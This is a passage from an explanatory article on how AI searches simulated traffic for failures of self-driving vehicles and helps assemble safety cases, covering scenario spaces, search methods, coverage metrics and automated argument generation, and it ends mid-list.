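# Using AI to generate safety cases for autonomous vehicles, and the problem of showing coverage

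## What a safety case for a self-driving vehicle has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies that build self-driving vehicles write safety cases to persuade regulators, insurers and themselves that a vehicle can go on the road. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, the draft of the United Nations' 2026 rules for automated driving required a safety case. Some researchers now use AI to search simulated traffic for situations in which the vehicle fails, and others use it to assemble the results into the written argument. The hard part of both tasks is showing coverage, which means showing that the tested situations represent the ones that matter.

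An automated driving system (ADS), the subject of the tests, is the hardware and software that does all of a vehicle's driving whenever the system is on. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires an ADS to steer, accelerate and brake, monitor the road, plan manoeuvres, respond to other road users and signal to them. Choosing the destination and scheduling the trip are not part of the driving task. A driverless taxi has an ADS, but a car that steers itself while a person watches the road does not.

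No ADS can drive everywhere, so developers design each one for an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions in which it has to work. An ODD might be the motorways of one region in dry weather, or the inside of one multi-storey car park. Software that is safe in the car park may be unsafe on the motorway, so a claim that an ADS is safe has no definite meaning unless it specifies the ODD.

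### Scenarios

Makers of driver-assistance systems have usually tested their products by driving them for many kilometres. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer judged in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) that this would cost too much at higher levels of automation, and proposed deliberately varying the traffic instead. These tests are built from scenarios, short stretches of traffic that engineers can describe at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a car follows a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve". A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, such as the width of the lanes, the radius of the curve and the position of each vehicle. A concrete scenario gives each parameter one value, and only this kind can run in a simulator or on a test track.

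*On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) writes a logical scenario as a set of pairs {(ψᵢ, [aᵢ, bᵢ])}, where the parameter ψᵢ ranges from aᵢ to bᵢ. It writes a concrete scenario as a set {(ψᵢ, xᵢ)}, where each value xᵢ lies between aᵢ and bᵢ. *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique* (2020) gives a two-parameter example in which a car drives at 50 to 100 kilometres an hour and a pedestrian walks at 1 to 2 metres a second. One concrete scenario has the car at 60 kilometres an hour and the pedestrian at 1.1 metres a second, and adding a pass/fail criterion makes it a test case.

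The scenario space is the set of all concrete scenarios that a chosen list of parameters and ranges can express. Menzel and colleagues point out that this space is infinite where the ranges are continuous. Even coarse sampling can leave too many scenarios to run. Ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion combinations, and a simulator that took one second over each would run for more than 300 years. Engineers can attach probabilities to the ranges, so that common speeds count for more than rare ones, and rule out impossible combinations, such as an overtaking car that is slower than the car it overtakes, but the space usually remains far too large to run in full.

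### Claims, argument and evidence

British rules for the chemical industry required safety cases in the 1980s, according to Wagner and Carlan's *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (2024), and engineers also write them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. For vehicles that drive without human supervision, the usual reference is the American standard UL 4600. Wagner and Carlan quote its definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for one stated use in one stated environment.

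UL 4600 covers the quality of the safety argument, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, and contains no test that a vehicle can pass or fail. "We're not standardizing the product," the safety engineer Phil Koopman told the magazine. The first edition came out in April 2020, and the third, which added driverless trucks in 2023, keeps the same approach, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). A company therefore has considerable freedom in how it makes its case, and a reviewer has to judge reasoning as well as results.

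The reasoning in a safety case normally consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement about the system that may be true or false. Evidence is a fact that supports a claim, such as a test result or the result of a code inspection. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, usually by breaking a large claim into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each of them. These arguments are mostly inductive, meaning that the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it.

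Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standard way to draw a safety argument as a diagram. A claim is called a "goal", the reasoning that breaks it into smaller claims is a "strategy", and a piece of evidence is a "solution". Other boxes state the context in which a goal applies and the assumptions behind it. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, stress that the argument is valid only where the stated context applies.

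Take a car that parks itself after the driver has got out. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes such a system and one of its safety requirements, that the car must not collide with a pedestrian unless its own speed is zero. A planner computes the route and a path follower keeps the car on it. An object detector looks for obstacles, and an emergency brake acts when the detector reports one within a critical distance. An engineer could build this small GSN diagram from those parts:

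- Goal 1: while it parks itself, the car does not hit a pedestrian unless it is standing still.
  - Context: the car park, lighting and speeds named in the ODD.
  - Assumption: people on foot there move no faster than a stated speed.
  - Strategy: go through the parts that must work for the car to stop in time.
    - Goal 1.1: the object detector reports every pedestrian near the car's path early enough for the car to stop. Solution: miss rates on labelled images from car parks, listed by distance and by how much of the person is hidden.
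    - Goal 1.2: once the detector reports a pedestrian, the emergency brake stops the car before contact. Solution: stopping distances from a test track, wet and dry, with measurements of the software's delay.
    - Goal 1.3: the planner and path follower keep the car on a route, and at a speed, for which goals 1.1 and 1.2 hold. Solution: simulated parking runs, with the largest deviation from the planned path.

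Evidence for all three lower goals may not be enough to show that the top goal is met. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian in one video frame, loses them for two frames and then finds them again. The car may brake, release the brake and hit the pedestrian, even though the detector meets its target for misses and the brake meets its target for stopping distance. The fault is then in the strategy, which treated the parts as separable, and more tests of a single part would not reveal it. The top goal is also narrow. A car could meet it by never moving, or by stopping so suddenly that the car behind hits it, so a full safety case needs many such goals.

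### Why driving resists the method

Unlike a chemical plant, which stays in one place and whose operators decide who comes in, public roads are an "open context". *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) defines this as an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time, because it is too complex, too unpredictable or changes over time. Menzel and colleagues say in a footnote that, in their opinion, nobody can therefore write a complete set of requirements for a highly automated vehicle.

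Learned components make this worse because they have no detailed specification to check against. A reviewer can compare a hand-written braking routine with its specification line by line. Developers train an object detector on labelled images instead, and the data set takes the place of the detailed specification, as Paterson and colleagues explain. One high-definition video frame holds more than six million numbers, so nobody can list the possible inputs, let alone the right output for each.

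Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, takes the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" and asks what it leaves out. Engineers still have to settle what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the detector must find one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. Burton then writes the ideal requirement as a contract. For every input i in the set I of possible inputs, if certain assumptions A about the surroundings hold, then the output of the learned system M must satisfy a guarantee G:

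∀i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Nobody can prove that a realistic system satisfies its guarantee for every input that meets the assumptions. Instead, the engineer must show that the guarantee holds for these inputs with at least a chosen probability, weighting each input by how often it occurs in the operational design domain (ODD).

Calculating the failure rate on the road requires weighting each input by how often it occurs, which nobody knows exactly. Counting failures among the tested inputs as if every input were equally likely is simpler but can be badly misleading. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 10 of 1,000 test images, and all ten misses are among the 50 images taken at night. The measured failure rate is 1% overall, but 20% among the night images. If the car does 40% of its driving at night, and the night images are typical, the rate on the road is 8%.

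A claim in a safety case may become false when developers retrain the vehicle's detector or change its planner. Wagner and Carlan warn that an out-of-date safety case gives a false sense of safety, and want engineers to update and review it after every safety-relevant change. Some changes also introduce hazards that the old safety case did not cover. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) concerns vision-language-action systems, which drive partly on a user's instructions. Earlier, hand-made safety cases for learned driving systems do not address the hazards of relying on such instructions.

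### Two jobs for AI

One job is to find dangerous situations. Nobody can simulate every possible scenario, so an algorithm uses the results of earlier simulations to choose the next one and steer the search towards collisions. *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation*, the source of the pedestrian example above, does this with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward. The result is a set of concrete scenarios in which the vehicle failed or nearly failed.

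The other job is to assemble the argument. A program takes a template of claims, fills in the details of one vehicle, links each claim to its evidence and produces a document. The two jobs are best kept separate, because success at one is little evidence of success at the other. Good drafting can't make up for a danger that the search missed, and a program can link a good test result to the wrong claim.

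The reasons for automating are mostly practical. There are too many simulations for engineers to pick by hand. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) calls fitting safety case templates to a particular system "both costly and time-consuming", and finds the upkeep especially hard when requirements change or a learned component degrades. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), engineers have traditionally written the safety case by hand, often as the last step of development. That suits a product that is finished when it leaves the factory, but works rather badly for a car with regular software updates, because each update may require engineers to revise a long document whose claims depend on one another.

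Loba and colleagues deny that a sound safety argument will emerge from accumulating evidence. They relay a warning from other safety engineers that people who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have, a bias that has already contributed to severe incidents in aviation. Automation makes this mistake easier, and a program that turns test results into claims could repeat it much faster.

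### The argument in five premises

If AI does both jobs, the case for the vehicle comes down to this:

1. The scenario description contains every kind of situation that matters.
2. The search found the dangerous parts of the scenario space, or put an upper limit on their weight, meaning the probability that the vehicle meets them.
3. Results from simulation, and from earlier versions of the software, hold for the present vehicle on the road.
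4. The document reports the evidence faithfully, and each step of its reasoning follows.
5. The risk that remains meets an accepted standard of "enough".

Therefore the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in its ODD.

The car industry's established definition of safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. Under the European Commission's 2022 text, risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall for occupants and other road users than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

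Any one of the premises can fail while the other four hold. For example, the parking car's engineers might describe pedestrians only by position, direction and walking speed. A search could then try every combination of these and still miss a child sitting behind a pillar, because the description has no parameter for posture. Adding that parameter fixes the first premise, but the second can still fail, because the fatal combination of posture, lighting and approach angle may occupy such a small part of the search space that the search never tests it. Simulations without a failure are weak evidence that the car is safe unless the engineers can show either that the search would find such a combination or that it is extremely rare.

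The third premise fails if the simulator leaves out the glare of headlights on wet concrete, so that the detector works in simulation but not in the car park. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, therefore want engineers to establish confidence in the simulation itself, which may mean checking both how it models the vehicle and the software that runs the simulation. The premise also fails if the results were correct but the developers have since retrained the detector.

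The fourth premise can fail in two ways. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. If a program copies last year's miss rate into this year's safety case, the resulting argument may be valid but is not sound. The argument is invalid if the program infers "no collisions" from "no collisions in daylight".

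Even with complete, current and honest evidence, the remaining risk may be too high. Somebody has to set the threshold, and there are different kinds to choose from. The automotive standard ISO 21448 gives a maximum number of incidents per hour as one example, and Wagner and Carlan add that what counts as unreasonable risk depends on an organisation's appetite for risk. The new UN rules instead require the vehicle to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

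If a premise is false, the safety case no longer gives anyone a reason to believe the car is safe, although the car may still be safe. Strength in one premise cannot make up for weakness in another, and modest doubts about each add up. A reviewer who gives each of the five premises a 90% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all five are true at about 59%.

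## How machine learning searches for risky regions

A search for danger needs a definition of danger that a computer can evaluate. Engineers write the parameter values of a concrete scenario as a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and the scenario space as D. A simulator runs the vehicle through x, and a formula known as the risk score converts the recording into a number f(x), which is higher for a more dangerous run. Once the engineers have set a threshold δ, the risky region is the set of scenarios that score above it:

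R = {x ∈ D : f(x) > δ}

*Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) defines the problem slightly more generally, as a tuple (S, D, F, O). S is the system under test, D is the search domain, and F is one or more scores. O is a "test oracle", a rule that labels each result as a pass or a fail. The simplest such rule is a threshold.

*Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) defines these terms for an industrial valet parking system, much like the parking car in the previous section. The scenario has three parameters: the car's speed (0.3 to 3 metres a second), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 2 metres a second), and the time at which the pedestrian sets off (0 to 5 seconds into the run). One score measures how close the car comes to the pedestrian, with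 extra weight for a pedestrian in front of the car. The other is the car's speed at that moment. A run fails if the car is both too close and too fast.

Teams score risk differently. Many use time to collision, the time left before contact if both parties keep their present course and speed. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers and defined a critical scenario as one that causes a potential risk of harm and needs explicit consideration. That definition sets no numerical threshold, so each team has to choose its own, and a looser threshold enlarges the risky region without any change to the car.

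### One failure, many failures, or the boundary

Researchers use the same algorithms for three goals. One failure is enough to show that a vehicle is not ready. Developers who want to repair the vehicle need many different failures, because a hundred collisions with the same cause lead to one repair. A safety case requires more than either, because it includes claims about scenarios that nobody ran. Supporting those claims requires knowing, at least roughly, where the boundary between safe and risky scenarios lies, and that there are no other risky regions.

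Some methods search directly for the boundary between passed and failed tests. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs* uses a support vector machine, a classifier that separates passed from failed tests with a surface placed as far as possible from the nearest test on either side. The surface depends on the tests already run, so if none has fallen in a small, separate risky region, the classifier will label that whole region safe.

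### Bayesian optimisation

A realistic simulation can take minutes, so it pays to think before each run. Bayesian optimisation does this with a cheap statistical model of the risk score, which engineers call a surrogate. It works in a loop:

1. Simulate a few scenarios scattered over the scenario space.
2. Fit the surrogate to the results, so that it gives a predicted risk and an uncertainty for every scenario, including those nobody has run.
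3. Choose the next scenario by a rule that weighs predicted risk against uncertainty.
4. Simulate it, add the result to the data, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar scenarios have similar risk. A kernel function k(x, x′) expresses how similar two scenarios are. The common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²)

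where s is the uncertainty far from any data and ℓᵢ is the distance over which parameter i has to change before the risk changes much. Let y hold the scores observed so far, K the kernel values between all pairs of simulated scenarios, and k* the kernel values between a new scenario x* and each simulated one. The predicted risk μ and uncertainty σ at x* are then

μ(x*) = k*ᵀ K⁻¹ y
σ²(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ K⁻¹ k*

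Suppose a scenario has two parameters, the pedestrian's speed and the distance from the car at which the pedestrian steps out. The score runs from 0 (no danger) to 1 (collision), s is 0.5, and ℓ is 0.5 metres a second for speed and 2 metres for distance. One simulation, at 1 metre a second and 6 metres, scored 0.6. For a pedestrian moving at 1.5 metres a second at the same distance, the formulas give a predicted risk of 0.36 and an uncertainty of 0.40. For a pedestrian at the original speed but 10 metres away, they give 0.08 and 0.50, because the only data point is too far away to inform the prediction much.

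A popular rule for step 3, the upper confidence bound, picks the scenario with the largest value of μ + wσ. With w = 1, the rule picks the faster pedestrian (0.76 against 0.58 for the distant pedestrian). With w = 4, it picks the distant pedestrian (2.06 against 1.95). A small w keeps the search near known danger ("exploitation"), and a large w sends it to untested regions ("exploration"). If the engineer runs the faster pedestrian scenario and the score is 0.9, the refitted surrogate raises the predicted risk at 2 metres a second and 6 metres from 0.08 to 0.53, and the search is likely to go there soon.

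*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) tests the method on a problem whose answer was already known. A motion planner had to follow or overtake a slower vehicle on a straight two-lane highway. The team first simulated a full grid of 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 scenarios, varying the two vehicles' speeds and the gap between them. The car left the road in 56 scenarios, and in another 52 the planner found no solution even at the start.

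The team then ran four versions of the search ten times each, with at most 150 simulations per run. Two versions used Thompson sampling, which draws one random function from the surrogate and picks the scenario where that function is highest. Both versions found both kinds of failure. The other two used a greedier rule, "probability of improvement", which picks the scenario most likely to produce a worse result than any so far. A greedy search tends to stay close to a failure once it has found one, and these two versions missed one of the two kinds in five of ten runs and two of ten runs, respectively.

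Awasthi and colleagues report that the search needed an order of magnitude fewer simulations than the full grid, with averages below 100. But the full grid is a weak baseline. The two kinds of failure occupy 8% of it, so random sampling from the grid would find both in fewer than 40 runs on average. The comparison shows that running the whole grid is unnecessary, but not that the surrogate does better than random sampling.

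A second test, with six parameters and a grid of 19,800 scenarios, showed how a risk score can mislead the search. The score was the car's largest sideways displacement, and one run needed 472 simulations to find a case in which the planner had no solution. Such cases made up 3.6% of the grid, so random picking would need about 28 simulations on average. When the planner fails at the start, the car never moves and the displacement stays at its starting value, which looks like safe driving, so the search was learning to avoid these failures. It did much better when the team alternated between displacement and the planner's status as the score.

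This planner also treated the distance to other vehicles as a hard constraint, so no run ended in a collision. A search that counted only collisions would have missed the thousands of scenarios on the larger grid in which the car left the road.

The runs ended when the search had found one case of each known kind of failure. The team knew how many kinds there were only from the full grid. No such grid exists for a real vehicle with dozens of parameters, so a team testing one can't know when to stop searching.

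### An early experiment in CARLA

In *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested a car with a learned controller and a separate emergency brake in CARLA, an open driving simulator. They varied seven things: the road segment, rain, cloud, time of day, traffic density, and two camera faults, blur and occlusion. They also set constraints to keep the sequence of scenes plausible. For example, rain and cloud could change by at most 5 percentage points from one scene to the next, and the sun could move by at most 10 degrees.

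The risk score was the sum of two parts. One was an estimated collision rate, which the team calculated from a diagram of the ways an obstacle in the road could lead to a crash. This rate depended on image quality, how unusual the camera images were, rain and the type of road. The other part was a penalty for the car's driving errors: 0.7 for running a stop sign, 0.8 for running a red light, and a term for leaving the route. A scene was "high-risk" if its total exceeded 0.65, the 95th percentile of the scores in an earlier set of calibration scenes.

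The team compared two new samplers with three standard ones. Random Neighborhood Search picks scenes at random until it finds a high-risk one, explores the area around that scene until the scene has enough close neighbours, and then jumps elsewhere. Guided Bayesian Optimization follows the loop described above and uses the upper confidence bound to choose the next scene, but searches only within the constraints. The standard samplers were a grid, random sampling, and a Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly over a space. Each sampler produced 250 scenes. The last column below is calculated from the others.

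| Sampler | High-risk scenes | Clusters | Diversity score | Search time (minutes) | High-risk scenes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 56% | 2 | 0.135 | 309 | 27 |
| Random | 66% | 3 | 0.02 | 323 | 31 |
| Halton | 71% | 2 | 0.07 | 315 | 34 |
| Random Neighborhood Search | 83% | 6 | 0.193 | 332 | 38 |
| Guided Bayesian Optimization | 92% | 4 | 0.632 | 897 | 15 |

Guided Bayesian Optimization has the highest yield per scene, although the team gave it a head start by supplying the random sampler's results. Its yield per hour is the lowest because the computing time for its surrogate model grows with the cube of the number of scenes. This extra computing would hardly matter if each scene took an hour to simulate, but here each took little more than a minute.

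If only 5% of calibration scenes exceed the threshold and two thirds of random scenes do, the calibration scenes must have been far milder than the space being searched. The 66% for random sampling is also a rough estimate of how much of that space is risky by this definition, and a region that large is not hard to find. A sampler could have scored 100% by drawing every scene from one small part of it, such as rain with a blurred camera.

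Ramakrishna and colleagues also report few actual infractions despite the high risk scores, because the controller was well trained and the emergency brake worked. Most of the high scores must therefore have come from the estimated collision rate. The samplers control some of the variables that feed into that estimate, including rain, road type and camera faults, so a high yield partly shows that a sampler has found the settings that the formula scores as risky.

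To measure variety, the team grouped each sampler's scenes into clusters by their variables and calculated how much the average risk differed between clusters. They counted more clusters and a larger difference as better coverage of the search space. But a sampler can get a higher cluster count by concentrating its scenes, which is nearly the opposite of covering the space. Random Neighborhood Search has six clusters because it gathers scenes around each danger it finds. The Halton sequence, which is designed to leave no large gaps, has only two clusters with a weak separation between them, presumably because an evenly spread sample has no clumps.

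Even so, the scenes showed that the car did badly at dusk in heavy rain, and the team retrained the controller on the original data plus 50 high-risk scenes. The number of test scenes with infractions fell from 11 to 6 out of 80. The retrained controller still ran red lights, as the original had.

### Adaptive stress testing

Bayesian optimisation fixes the whole scenario before the run begins, whereas adaptive stress testing changes it at every time step, for example by making a pedestrian speed up or adding an error to a sensor reading. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes the aim as finding the most likely path to a failure, and demonstrates the method on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. A reinforcement learning agent chooses the changes and receives a higher reward for a collision that needs less unusual behaviour.

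Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles an hour. At each step the learner sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's measurements. The reward has three cases:

- 0 when the car hits a pedestrian.
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) if the time runs out without a collision.
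- −log(1 + M) at every other step, where M, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the action is from the expected one in units of its normal variation.

The large penalty pushes the learner to find a collision, and the distance term signals when it is getting closer to one. The small penalties then steer it towards collisions in which everyone behaves almost normally.

Koren and colleagues found collisions in all three set-ups. Deep reinforcement learning, which stores its strategy in a neural network, needed 800,000 to 1 million simulator steps. Monte Carlo tree search, an older method that builds a tree of possible action sequences, needed 491 million and 1.6 billion steps in two of the set-ups but 1.85 million in the third.

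That easy set-up was also the only informative one. The car hit a pedestrian who started a little way back from the road and kept walking, because its software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. This is a design fault, and the remedy is to make the car look beyond the kerb. In the other two set-ups, the learner steered a pedestrian into the car. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for these collisions and conclude that designers can't learn from them what to improve. Their learner had searched for any collision, and they suggest searching only for collisions that are the car's responsibility, which requires a formal model of blame.

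"Most likely" here means most likely under the team's model of a pedestrian, who on average holds a steady course and ignores the car. The penalty is also only a proxy for probability. Under the bell-shaped distribution that the model assumes, an action at distance M lowers the log-probability by M²/2. One violent swerve at M = 3 gets a penalty of 1.39, while three mild ones at M = 1 get 2.08 in total, so training favors the violent swerve. But the violent swerve lowers the log-probability by 4.5 and the three mild ones lower it by only 1.5 in total, so the mild ones are much more likely under the assumed distribution.

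Later work addressed other weaknesses. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, observed that the method tends to find unavoidable failures and to rediscover the same types. They built knowledge about driving into the search and found a larger and more varied set of failures. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, pointed out that a learner rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those and never find a failure. They used an algorithm designed for problems with rare rewards and found failures without the hint about distance.

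Even when adaptive stress testing works perfectly, it returns a path to failure, not a risky region. Lee's variant, which looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, may be more useful for a safety case because it could show what a software update has broken.

### Scenarios from diffusion and language models

The methods described so far need an engineer to choose the parameters. Newer methods learn from recorded traffic what a scenario can look like. A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it, step by step, into trajectories for all the vehicles in a scene. Engineers can steer each step towards more dangerous trajectories. Running many steps is slow, so *RiskFlow* (2026) replaces them with one.

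Language models usually supply the idea for the scenario. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses GPT-4o mini to turn the summary and diagram of a crash report into a formal description. A program then generates thousands of variations in weather, behaviour and timing from that description. These variations cover situations close to one real crash very densely but provide little evidence about any others. In *AnchorDrive* (2026), a language model first acts out the scenario, and a diffusion model then regenerates the motion.

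*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a description such as "a vehicle cuts in at a short gap" into a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and when. A type checker returns any errors for repair. A solver then makes the smallest change to an existing scene that satisfies the specification. It first moves the attacking vehicle while the car under test carries on without reacting, and then works out how the car could respond. This order prevents the attack from adapting to the car's response. It also produces an example of how the car could have avoided the crash, which shows that a planner's failure in that scenario was avoidable.

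For cut-ins and sudden braking by the vehicle in front, 71% of 400 attempts produced a valid scenario, compared with 57% for a hand-tuned method. For turning and crossing scenarios, the rate was 15% or lower, and in one of the two data sets the rate for turning was close to zero. The language models made less difference than readers might infer from the 71% rate. Across six models, having the model write specifications produced 152 valid scenarios in 698 attempts, while the rival approach, in which the model writes the optimisation code, produced 100. In the comparison the team had chosen in advance, the difference was 4 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

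Zeng and colleagues then tested how many of NHTSA's 37 pre-crash types the pipeline could reach, counting a type as reached if the pipeline produced at least one valid scenario for it. Of the 37 types, 23 involve another road user, public data could express 16, and the pipeline reached 11. Although the pipeline succeeded in 71% of its attempts on two families, the 11 types it reached account for 46.9% of American crashes.

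The same experiments show how much the label "safety-critical" depends on the constant that sets how hard an attack must be. In the braking scenarios, the car could typically avoid the crash by slowing at 0.5 metres per second squared, which is gentler than an ordinary stop at a traffic light. When the team required a harder attack, the typical deceleration needed rose to 2.0 metres per second squared, and the number of valid scenarios in 100 attempts fell from 73 to 64. Comparing two generators by how many valid scenarios they produce is therefore fair only if their attacks are equally hard.

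Other measures from 2026 have similar limits. *SaFeR* (2026) reports a collision rate measured while the car under test replays its recorded route without reacting. A high rate shows that the attacking vehicle aims well, but not how the car would cope if it could react. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) adds a measure of how widely the points of impact are spread around the car. A set of crashes could score well on this measure even if they all happened at one junction in one kind of weather.

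The best evidence that generated scenes are useful comes from training planners on them. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) generates scenes that target a specific planner's weaknesses, then trains that planner on them. This reduced the collision rate in interactive simulation from 28.0% to 12.2% for the planner SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. Adversarial scenes that did not target a specific planner helped SparseDrive but not DiffusionDrive, whose collision rate was 38.8%.

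A risky region is therefore specific to one vehicle running one version of its software. Awasthi and colleagues object to reinforcement learning because the learner has to start again whenever the driving software changes. Scenes used for training also lose much of their value as tests, as exam questions do once students have practised on them.

### Automated critics in industry

Companies run such searches too. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a valet parking project at the supplier DENSO that gave every simulated test a fitness value and used the open-source tool OpenSBT to search for tests with worse values. Waymo (2022), which runs driverless taxis, described a more manual method in which staff staged a dangerous situation on a closed track, recorded it, and then changed the positions and speeds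 in simulation to make a collision more likely.

Waymo has since automated much of the judging. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Critic", a model that flags poor behaviour in driving logs. Other software generates better alternatives as training data, a simulator tests the retrained driving software, and the Critic checks whether the problem has gone. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic examines the millions of miles that the cars drive each week, plus tens of billions in simulation. Its criteria include safety, traffic law and comfort.

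The Critic is a learned risk score, and the search is only as good as that score. Waymo writes that without a good Critic the driver risks "grading its own homework". But the driver, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model. If that model has never learned to recognise a person lying in the road, the driver may fail to stop, the simulator may never produce the case, and the Critic may not flag the failure. Waymo does have checks that depend less on the Critic, above all real trips, where a crash comes to light even if the Critic misses it. A safety case that relied on the Critic would still need evidence of how often the Critic misses problems that people catch.

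### Variety and coverage

The figures in this section mostly measure yield (the share of runs that were risky) or variety (how much the risky runs differ from one another). The list of scenarios found is enough to calculate both. Coverage of the risky region also depends on the dangers that nobody found, because its denominator includes them. If the parking car has one risky region at short distances and another, far smaller, for people who run out from behind a pillar, a search could return 230 failures in four clusters, all from short distances. Its yield and variety would be the same if the second region did not exist.

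Sorokin and colleagues found a way to measure the difference on small problems. They ran a fine grid over the whole search space and kept the failures as a reference set Z. For a set X of failures that a search has found, they averaged the distance from each reference failure to the nearest found one:

CID(X) = (1/|Z|) Σ_{z∈Z} min_{x∈X} d(z, x)

A low "coverage inverted distance" means that the tests found a failure near every part of the described risky region. The study compared random testing with NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm that breeds new tests from the best earlier ones and optimises several scores at once. On the valet parking system, random testing covered the failures better under one definition of failure and equally well under two stricter ones. On a system that reads handwritten digits, random testing did better under all three. Adding a reward for novelty to NSGA-II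 roughly halved the gap but did not make it better than random testing.

Their explanation is that an algorithm optimising two scores converges on the best trade-offs between them, such as the closest approach for each speed. Those trade-offs form a line, while the failures fill an area, so even a search that works perfectly concentrates its tests along one edge of the risky region. The argument applies to any method of this family, however well tuned, but not to searches designed to spread out their tests.

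*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), a replication study, also compared guided search with random testing. It gave a reinforcement-learning tester and a random baseline four hours each and repeated the comparison 20 times. The two caused violations of about the same share of the safety and functional requirements. Guided search may still be useful where failures are very rare, because random testing may find none at all, whereas the risky regions in these studies were fairly large.

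Random testing can also estimate the failure rate on the road if engineers sample scenarios as often as they occur there. A guided search deliberately oversamples risky scenarios, so a yield of 92% can't be used to estimate how often a car will meet danger unless engineers correct for the bias, as in importance sampling.

The reference set is the weak point of this way of measuring coverage. Sorokin and colleagues warn that building one is probably infeasible for larger systems, because it requires running the same grid that the search was meant to avoid. An alternative is to plant faults in the software and count how many the tests find. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) did this with seven faults and many simulated road maps. Maps designed to cover more situations revealed an average of 5.05 faults, compared with 4.50 for random maps, a difference that the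 researchers did not consider significant. Because the total number of planted faults is known, testers can calculate the share found, but the search may do worse on faults that nobody thought to plant.

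## Assembling a safety case by program

The searches above produce simulated runs, and a safety case has to link each result to the claim it supports. In rule-based generation, a program makes these links by filling in a safety case pattern, the kind of template mentioned in the first section. It starts from the top claim and breaks it into smaller claims by fixed rules until each of the smallest claims matches a piece of evidence. The same inputs always give the same argument, which makes the result easier to audit than text from a language model. But a bad rule puts the same bad inference in every safety case that uses it.

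### A generator for a model car

*A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues, 2020) describes a generator from Vanderbilt University. Ramakrishna also led the CARLA experiment in the previous section. The paper's example is a remote-controlled car that follows another around an indoor track and has to brake before hitting it.

The generator needs two inputs. Design diagrams show which sensors and software modules each function of the car depends on. An evidence store lists 14 claims about single components, with the type of evidence and the assumptions behind each. One claim is that the lidar, a laser distance sensor, measures distances of up to 12 metres, assuming that the leading car is in range, the scanning motor works and the sensor has power.

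The program then repeats three operations:

- Seal: look in the evidence store for direct evidence for a goal and, if there is enough, close that branch of the argument.
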